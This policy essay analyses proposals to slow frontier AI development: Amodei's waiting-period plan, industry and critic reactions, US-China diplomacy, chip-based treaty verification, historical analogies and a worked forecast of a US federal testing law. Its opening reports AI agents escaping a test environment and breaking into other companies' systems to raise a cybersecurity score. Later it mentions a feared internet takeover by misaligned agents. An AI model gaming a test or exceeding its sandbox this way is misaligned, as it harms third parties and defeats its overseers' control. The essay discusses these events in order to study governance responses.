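On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

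A week later, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) counted more than 1,200 a day later. The signatories wanted the US government to back work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to slow automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

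The letter was much easier to accept than a pause, because a company could support it without giving anything up. OpenAI endorsed it, saying that the world might need to slow AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In support of the letter, Mowshowitz argues that governments and companies will be unable to coordinate in an emergency unless they prepare beforehand.

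### Amodei's plan

Amodei went further on 12 September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with China. He acknowledged that some of these steps might be much harder than others, and promised that Anthropic would take the first one on its own.

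On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what he wanted in American law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A new model with much greater abilities could not help to improve its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
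- The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, an evaluation group, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a company finished a much stronger model on 1 January, a 90-day wait would require its researchers to keep using the previous model to develop the next one until 1 April. Evaluators would have that time to find faults in the new model before it could pass them on to its successor.

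Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, and that it had postponed training its next model from November to January. That wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he recommends for everyone. A company that waits alone may fall behind, and he wrote that even six weeks was "very substantial" when American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

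He does not want a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and believes companies can build it safely.

### Supporters and critics

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on the day of Amodei's September essay. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay's general direction. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that they agreed less on the details in November. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Hassabis backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said there was no way forward without regulation.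 These statements are good evidence that large companies would accept some federal law, but weaker evidence that they would accept a 90-day wait.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of many small, specialised models could not. This is a reasonable objection to employing evaluators at every company, however small, but it applies less well to the waiting period, which would restrict only companies with a much stronger new model. The charge matters to the plan's chances because Sacks advises the president, who would have to sign the law.

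Other critics doubt Amodei's right to lead. In September, Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agreed that competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this objection by giving government the final decision. Mowshowitz (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) supports two other parts of the plan, which would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and allow companies to be held liable for harm even if they obeyed the federal rules. But he doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution would be enough to make superintelligence safe.

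People who want a full pause have tried to measure how little time the plan would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median estimates from a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
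| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland's group estimates that postponing one training run by six weeks delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. The figures are very uncertain and depend on the group's assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself. Lifland still calls the waiting period promising but wants a longer one.

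In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if Anthropic trained six more generations of models before losing control of them, waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days, and only if no progress happened during the waits. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have defended this position, and the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it.

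Lifland prefers an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. He believes making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

Amodei and Häggström disagree partly about whose choices matter. Häggström is asking what Anthropic should do. Anthropic could stop its own work, and Amodei says it would if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A worldwide pause would require decisions by many companies and at least two governments, and Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible is a judgment about what they would do.

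### What governments have done

The American government's main response by December 2026 was a voluntary accord, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

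Trump has been more willing to talk to China than his opposition to regulation might suggest. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026) quotes him as saying in May that he and President Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". They met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, but the two governments described these meetings differently.

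| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | The two countries will set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November | No immediate comment on the American announcement; Xi said AI must develop under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed; the treasury secretary said humans would always take part in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |

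The details of the September agreement come from the White House, as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Beijing was initially silent, but this does not mean that it disagreed. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the White House also announced that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

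The November claim is weaker. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the military agreement in a television interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government mentioned it in its written statements after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments published the agreement. Governments can also later disagree about what was said in a spoken understanding, as Moscow and Washington did in 1962 over how many test-ban inspections an American negotiator had offered.

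EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi risks little by favouring rules that Trump will reject, so his support does not show what China would accept. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) adds that new American restrictions on AI chips were already straining relations.

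On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Three years earlier, the United States and China had both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park, which committed them to even less.

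On 23 November, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the proposal. The United States can veto action by the Security Council but not a framework adopted by the General Assembly. But a framework would do little to restrain the countries with the strongest models if it did not include them.

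### Talks between Chinese and Western scientists

Unofficial talks have run alongside the official ones. In October 2023 Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, near Oxford. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" for AI systems. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The dialogues continued in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025.

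The Chinese participants have access to officials. Xue Lan, who attended the Beijing meeting, has led a government committee of experts on AI, and Xi wrote a personal letter to Yao in 2024. Xue and Yao also helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes.

Evidence that the dialogues changed policy is much weaker. Xi's language about human control resembles the scientists' statements, but Chinese government guidelines had already called for keeping AI under human control in 2021. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons may also have had other sources. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution had held talks on military AI since 2019, and the United States had adopted the same rule for its own forces in 2022.

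In the Pugwash talks on missile defence, American scientists first had to persuade their Soviet colleagues. The scientists in the AI dialogues already largely agree, so they have more to gain by persuading governments. That may currently be harder in Washington, where the president rejects global rules, than in Beijing.

### Counting chips

A treaty would need verification, and most proposals begin with the specialised chips used to train AI, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, whereas software can be copied in seconds. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and in practice a developer might use 40% of that capacity. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip would do roughly 3 × 10²¹ calculations. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law, would therefore need about 32,000 chips.

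That many chips would draw as much electricity as a small town, and satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and most of the factories are in Taiwan. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, trace it to a data centre, and visit regularly to check that it was still there. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues listed ten ways to detect illegal training or illegal data centres, including satellite images, energy monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers.

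Inspectors who know where the chips are still can't tell what they are being used for, since developers use the same ones to train models and to answer customers' questions. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that an inspector could later repeat part of the calculation and check that the result matched. Nobody has shown that this would work across a large data centre whose owner was trying to cheat. The inspectors would also need access to some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and possibly to military systems. As with atomic inspection, countries might refuse the transparency needed to enforce the agreement.

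Existing chips are another problem. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the chips were comparable to the H100, 140,000 would be enough for four simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ calculations each. China also makes its own chips, and its government would have to give inspectors access to the factories.

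Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the 32,000-chip run with 4,000 chips two years later. A treaty would have to lower its threshold repeatedly, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring any group more powerful than 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. Such a strict limit would leave a larger safety margin but be much easier to break in secret.

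Counting chips could not verify Amodei's waiting period, because a company's researchers could start using the new model without buying more chips. An inspector would have to know which model they were using. Amodei therefore relies on evaluators inside the companies. They might work well in California, but it is hard to imagine China admitting American evaluators to its laboratories, or the United States admitting Chinese ones. Lifland favours limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would be easier to measure than how dangerous a model is.

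### How well does the atomic analogy fit?

Zaidi and Dafoe drew lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan, but they also listed seven ways AI differs from nuclear technology. The table compares their 2021 list with the situation in December 2026.

| Difference in 2021 | December 2026 | Effect on the chance of an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Companies lead in AI; governments controlled early nuclear technology | Still true, but company leaders now ask for limits | Mixed |
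| AI research is more open | Less true, since companies keep their strongest models secret | Lower, because many people already have the knowledge |
| AI is more widespread and economically important | More true | Lower |
| The risks of AI are harder to recognise | Less true after OpenAI's agents attacked other companies | Lower, but less than in 2021 |
| AI accidents are harder to prevent | Still true | Mixed: more need for an agreement, but less certainty about what it should require |
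| AI is harder to verify | Still true, although few factories make advanced chips | Lower |
| The value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate; AI's shows no obvious limit | Still true | Lower |

Two of the four differences they noted in the historical setting also make an agreement on AI harder. In 1946, the world had just been through a catastrophic war and had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities. AI has not caused comparable harm. The other two differences favour an agreement, because today's great powers know more about each other and share more interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did. Trump and Xi planned to meet four times in 2026, while Truman and Stalin met only at Potsdam.

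Another difference is that the United States alone had the bomb in 1946 and proposed to give it up only as the last step. The United States and China both have advanced AI now, so neither would have to disarm first. But a freeze would keep China in second place, which it might resent as much as the Soviet Union resented the American monopoly.

The comparison gives more reason for pessimism than optimism about a treaty to halt AI. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that it is a single case, and that a shock at the right moment might have changed its outcome. People who propose an atomic agency for AI also usually mean the one founded in 1957, not the one Baruch wanted. Governments created it only after three of them had the bomb, and it has never had the power to take away their weapons. An AI agency on that model might be able to inspect countries that had promised not to build superintelligence, but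 it probably couldn't stop the countries in the lead.

### Judgements that have already proved wrong

Tegmark's 2023 remark that no company could pause alone now looks too pessimistic. OpenAI stopped training after its agents escaped, and Anthropic postponed a training run although no law or competitor required it to. But both interruptions were short, and neither company has stopped improving its models. Few people would have expected Trump to announce talks with China on superintelligence in 2026, since his government had refused to sign even a general declaration at a Paris AI summit in February 2025.

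Predictions of rapid change have been less accurate. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on enforceable red lines for AI by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, governments have not done so, and Guterres is asking for another year. The summary of Berkowitz's September 2026 article said the day the companies endorsed a slower pace "may go down as the day AI changed". Eleven weeks later, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

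In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the whole internet. Nobody can fully judge that warning before September 2027. His view that a general pause is infeasible may be harder to check, because neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered the other a pause. If each assumes the other would refuse, neither will learn whether the other would have agreed.

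## What separated adopted proposals from rejected ones, and how to estimate a new one's chances

The five historical campaigns offer some guidance on how the people who must agree to a new rule will respond to it. The table compares the campaigns on six features. Nuclear testing has two columns because the same three governments failed to agree on a complete ban but accepted a partial one.

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Complete test ban, 1958–63 | Partial test ban, 1963 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | CFCs, 1987 | Carbon dioxide cuts, 1988–2005 |
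|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | Two rival powers | Three nuclear powers | Three nuclear powers | One funding agency and the scientists it paid | Dozens of governments, a few producers | Most governments and nearly everyone who burned fuel |
| Cost to the strongest opponent | Very high: Soviet secrecy and a future bomb | High: foreign inspectors on Soviet soil | Low | Low: delayed experiments | Low: 2% of DuPont's revenue | Very high: coal companies had nothing else to sell |
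| Substitute | None | None | Underground tests | Weakened bacteria and safer laboratories | In use for sprays, in development for the rest | None at a similar price |
| Verification | Hard | Hard underground | Easy from outside | Fairly easy for the funder | Fairly easy: few factories | Fairly easy from fuel records |
| Did the proposers control the means? | No | No | No | Largely | No | No |
| Small first step, easy to tighten? | No | No | Small, but with no procedure for tightening | No: strict at first, then looser | Yes | Yes, in the 1992 convention |
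| Result | Rejected | Not agreed | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted | Emissions rose by a third |

How much the strongest opponent stood to lose matches the results best. That opponent stood to lose little in the three proposals that succeeded and a lot in the three that failed. Whether the opponent had a substitute for what it gave up also matches the results, largely because a substitute reduced the loss. The Soviet Union could give up atmospheric tests because it could still test underground.

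The number of parties is a poor predictor of adoption, since two governments failed to agree on atomic energy and dozens agreed on CFCs. Verification mattered most between military rivals. Governments can estimate carbon dioxide emissions well from fuel records, but this did not make them cut emissions. The biologists could adopt their rules quickly because they controlled their own experiments, but the partial test ban and the ozone treaty succeeded even though scientists had no such control. A small first step helped with ozone, but emissions kept rising after the first climate convention, which was just as modest.

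Hindsight probably makes cost look like a better guide than it was. In 1987 CFC producers said a complete phase-out was impossible, and a careful observer might have rated their costs as high. We rate them as low partly because the companies later gave up CFCs without much trouble.

### Interests, persuasion and timing

The table favours an explanation based on interests and power, in which governments and companies accept proposals that do little harm to their interests and block those that do a lot. This explains the failures well, but not why some actors changed their minds. DuPont's business hardly changed between September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and March 1988, when the company decided to stop making CFCs. The main change was stronger evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone.

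Persuasion seems to have worked best on actors who could agree without losing much. DuPont's decision supports the rival view that experts change policy by persuading people. But scientists also warned governments about carbon dioxide and the atomic arms race, and they persuaded far fewer of those who would have had to give something up.

A third explanation is timing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent "streams". In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem, often after a disaster. In the second, specialists develop and refine proposals, sometimes for years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, such as elections and changes in public mood. A policy window is a short period when the three come together, and advocates with a proposal ready can attach it to a current problem.

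The partial test ban fits Kingdon's account. President Eisenhower offered one in April 1959 and Khrushchev rejected it, but the idea was still available after the Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener on an agreement. In a recent example from Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat to support an AI bill that would override state laws. According to the legal think tank LawAI, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, motivated her to join him.

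But a window is not enough if an opponent has a lot to lose. In 1946 the world had just seen what atomic bombs could do, and the Americans had a detailed plan ready, but Stalin refused. Kingdon's account is also hard to disprove, because people tend to call a moment a window only after a proposal has passed.

### What five chosen cases cannot show

With so few cases, some feature will often match the results by luck. If each of the six features in the table were a coin toss unrelated to adoption, a given feature would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six results, and the chance that at least one would match them all is about 9%. A historian who considered 40 such features before choosing which to report would have a 47% chance of finding a perfect match. The two test bans also involved the same governments in the same years, so the table contains fewer than six independent cases.

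The cases are also all famous, so the table would not show whether low-cost proposals often fail because no official bothers with them, as happened with the letters that American cities stopped sending. The comparison is therefore useful for choosing questions to ask about a new proposal, but it cannot provide a probability of adoption.

### Five recurring mistakes

- People took technical agreement for political agreement. In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War agreed on a network to detect nuclear tests, but they left open who would run it and who would send inspectors, and governments never settled this.
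- They neglected the opponent's position. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report put a survey of uranium first because the plan would not work without one, although the survey would have exposed the sites that Soviet secrecy protected.
- They assumed that evidence would be enough. By June 1977 specialists had good reasons to think that the usual laboratory bacteria could not start an epidemic, but NIH took until January 1979 to relax its rules.
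- They copied the last success. Climate negotiators followed the sequence that had worked for ozone, although no DuPont was waiting to sell a replacement for coal. Public health campaigners have had a similar idea. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how the success of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty inspired calls for treaties on other causes of disease.
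- They treated present opposition as permanent. The US Commerce Department saw little prospect of an ozone treaty in March 1987, six months before governments signed one.

The first four mistakes usually make people too optimistic, and the last makes them too pessimistic. Someone who corrects only for the first four may therefore overcorrect.

### The chance of a federal testing law

As a worked example, we can estimate the probability that by the end of 2028 the United States will have enacted a federal law requiring outside testing of frontier AI models.

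The event being forecast needs a strict definition, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* has one worth copying. Both houses of Congress must pass a bill that creates binding requirements for AI, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. (RAND's forecasters gave such a law a 1% chance of passing before 2026, and none passed.) For this estimate, the law must also require someone other than the developer to test the most capable models.

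This definition excludes the voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The definition would include a law signed in December 2028 even if testing began much later.

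Several bills would qualify or come close. The bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have the Energy Department evaluate models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and nobody could deploy one without complying, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three newer ones:

| Bill | Who would test | Main power over developers | Sponsors |
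|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Block unsafe models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approve every advanced model before release | A Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | A Democrat |

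Bills expire when a Congress ends, so unless one of these passes before 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

The starting point is the share of past bills that became law. Nay (2017), in *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model*, counted 68,863 bills introduced in Congress between 2001 and 2015, of which 2,513 became law. That is 3.6%. To adjust it, first convert it to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

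2,513 / (68,863 − 2,513) ≈ 0.038, or about 1 to 26

Each relevant feature then multiplies the odds. The probability is the final odds divided by one plus those odds. The multipliers here are illustrative guesses, although some data support the second.

| Feature | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bill introduced | | 0.038 | 3.6% |
| Several similar bills, any of which could pass | × 3 | 0.114 | 10% |
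| The text could pass inside a larger law | × 1.5 | 0.170 | 15% |
| Sponsors will belong to the majority party from January 2027 | × 2 | 0.341 | 25% |
| Leading companies support some federal rules | × 2 | 0.682 | 41% |
| Supporters disagree about the contents | × 2/3 | 0.455 | 31% |
| The president prefers voluntary commitments | × 1/3 | 0.152 | 13% |

The first multiplier is only 3, although there are more than three bills, because they would mostly succeed or fail together. The second multiplier reflects the growing habit of combining many bills into one. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, found that 28% of the bills the House passed in the 2021–22 Congress became law on their own, while another 12% became law inside other legislation. Including that 12% multiplies the total by about 1.4. For Senate bills that had passed committee, the factor was about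 1.6.

Nay found that a bill's chances are much higher when its sponsor belongs to the majority party, and Democrats are about to take control of Congress. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, supports a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A party's senior committee member usually becomes chair when the party wins a majority.

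Company support also deserves some weight. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state AI bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. If the six companies do hire auditors, a federal requirement will cost them less, but they could also argue that the voluntary accord makes a law unnecessary.

Disagreement among supporters reduces a proposal's odds. It helped to stop the recombinant DNA bills of 1977 and 1978. Today's supporters of AI testing disagree about who should do it and whether federal law should override state laws. The Senate draft described in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would override them, but the three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in force.

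The largest reduction comes from the president, whose veto stands unless two-thirds of both houses vote to override it. If Trump came to accept a testing law and the last multiplier rose to 1, the estimate would be 31%. He has surprised observers before. According to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, people following an earlier order on testing thought for several days that lobbyists had killed it before he signed it. An adviser writing to the president should leave this multiplier out, because Jewell and Cherp recommend treating the reader's own choices as open.

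The features also overlap. Company support and the number of bills may both result from alarm about recent incidents. If so, the table counts that alarm twice and the estimate is too high.

### Changing the reference class

A different starting point can change the answer more than any multiplier. The next table gives four.

| Reference class | Share of successes | Adjustment | Chance by the end of 2028 |
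|---|---|---|---|
| All measures in Congress, 2023–24 | 1.4% | All six multipliers | 5% |
| Bills introduced, 2001–15 | 3.6% | All six multipliers | 13% |
| Bills passed by the House, 2021–22 | 40% | Company support and the president, then an assumed 60% chance that the House passes a testing bill | 18% |
| Recent Congresses asked for binding AI safety rules | 0 of 2 | Laplace's rule | 25% |

The first row uses figures from LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, which lists 19,315 measures, 275 of them (1.4%) completed. The list includes resolutions, most of which cannot become law, so 1.4% is too low a starting point for estimating a serious bill's chances.

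The second row has the most suitable data, but it includes many bills that nobody expected to pass. Nay found 296 other bills whose titles named President Obama's health care law, most of them attempts to change or repeal it, and none was enacted. The law itself began as a short bill about housing tax for members of the armed forces, and Congress replaced that bill's text. Counting bills is therefore an imperfect way to measure whether ideas become law.

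In the third row, a 40% chance gives odds of 0.67. Doubling the odds for company support and dividing them by three for the president gives a 31% chance. Multiplying that by the 60% chance of getting through the House gives 18%. This calculation leaves out the multipliers for party and for larger laws because the 40% already reflects those advantages.

The fourth row is based on the two Congresses in office since 2023. Neither has passed such a law, although the second still has a few weeks left. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills, showed only one enacted by August 2026, and it deals with intimate images. A base rate of zero would imply that success is impossible, so Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%. With only two real cases, the estimate depends mostly on the rule.

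A reasonable overall estimate is about 15%, and anything from 5% to 30% is defensible. Metaculus forecasters answered a broader question about compulsory outside evaluations. In June 2026 they gave a 35% chance, up from 25% the previous October, that a law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. A statute alone must be less likely than that, but these forecasts predate OpenAI's July incident and the Democrats' election victory.

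The estimate should change as bills advance. Volden and Wiseman found that between 31% and 47% of Senate bills that got beyond committee became law, including those inserted into other laws. Committee approval of a testing bill in 2027 would therefore be much better evidence that it will pass than another speech in favour of it. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but senators were saying the same week that no AI bill was moving (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

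### Why treaties are harder to estimate

Treaties have no comparable base rate because nobody keeps a list of all proposed treaties. The US Senate has voted down only about two dozen in its history, but presidents rarely submit a treaty they expect it to reject, and they never submitted the Kyoto Protocol. The Senate's record is therefore useful only for estimating the chances of a treaty that governments have already negotiated and the president has decided to submit.

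Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an AI treaty between the United States and China at 12% by 2030 and 36% by 2035. An adopted treaty could still fail. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues finding that treaties outside trade and finance have often failed to achieve their aims, and that enforcement provisions are the feature most likely to help.

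### When to propose something unlikely

The value of working on a proposal depends on how much the effort changes the chance of adoption and on what adoption would be worth. A proposal with a low chance can therefore still be worth pursuing, while a campaign for a law that was certain to pass anyway would be worth nothing. For example, if a testing law would prevent $10 billion in damage and a campaign would raise its chance of passing from 13% to 15%, the campaign would be worth $200 million, even though it would probably fail.

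High stakes are therefore one reason to propose something unlikely to be adopted. Another is that preparing a proposal can take little work. A few lawyers and engineers can draft a testing standard in months, and legislators may need one at short notice after an accident. Kingdon's account implies that people who start drafting only after the accident may miss the window. This is a stronger argument for having a text ready than for campaigning for it now.

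An ambitious proposal may also widen the range of measures others will accept. California's vetoed bill led to the expert report behind the state's 2025 law. Hashim and colleagues call it a remarkable shift that none of the three newer federal bills would override stronger state laws. But alarming incidents also made legislators more willing to act, so it is hard to tell how much earlier proposals contributed.

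These benefits have to be weighed against the drawbacks. Negotiations take years and, according to the article on the tobacco treaty, can fail or produce an unworkable agreement. If scientists promise success and don't deliver it, officials may be less willing to listen to them next time. Scientists can reduce this risk by being open about the odds, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was about its draft agreement.

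The most serious harm may be the neglect of a better alternative. In 1947, for example, Western experts dismissed the Soviet inspection proposal because they were committed to international ownership of atomic plants. If a group assigns all ten of its staff to a global ban on superintelligence, nobody is left to work on a testing law. Even if the ban would be worth far more, the group might do better to move a few people to the law, since the first person to work on a neglected proposal usually adds more than the tenth person on a crowded one.
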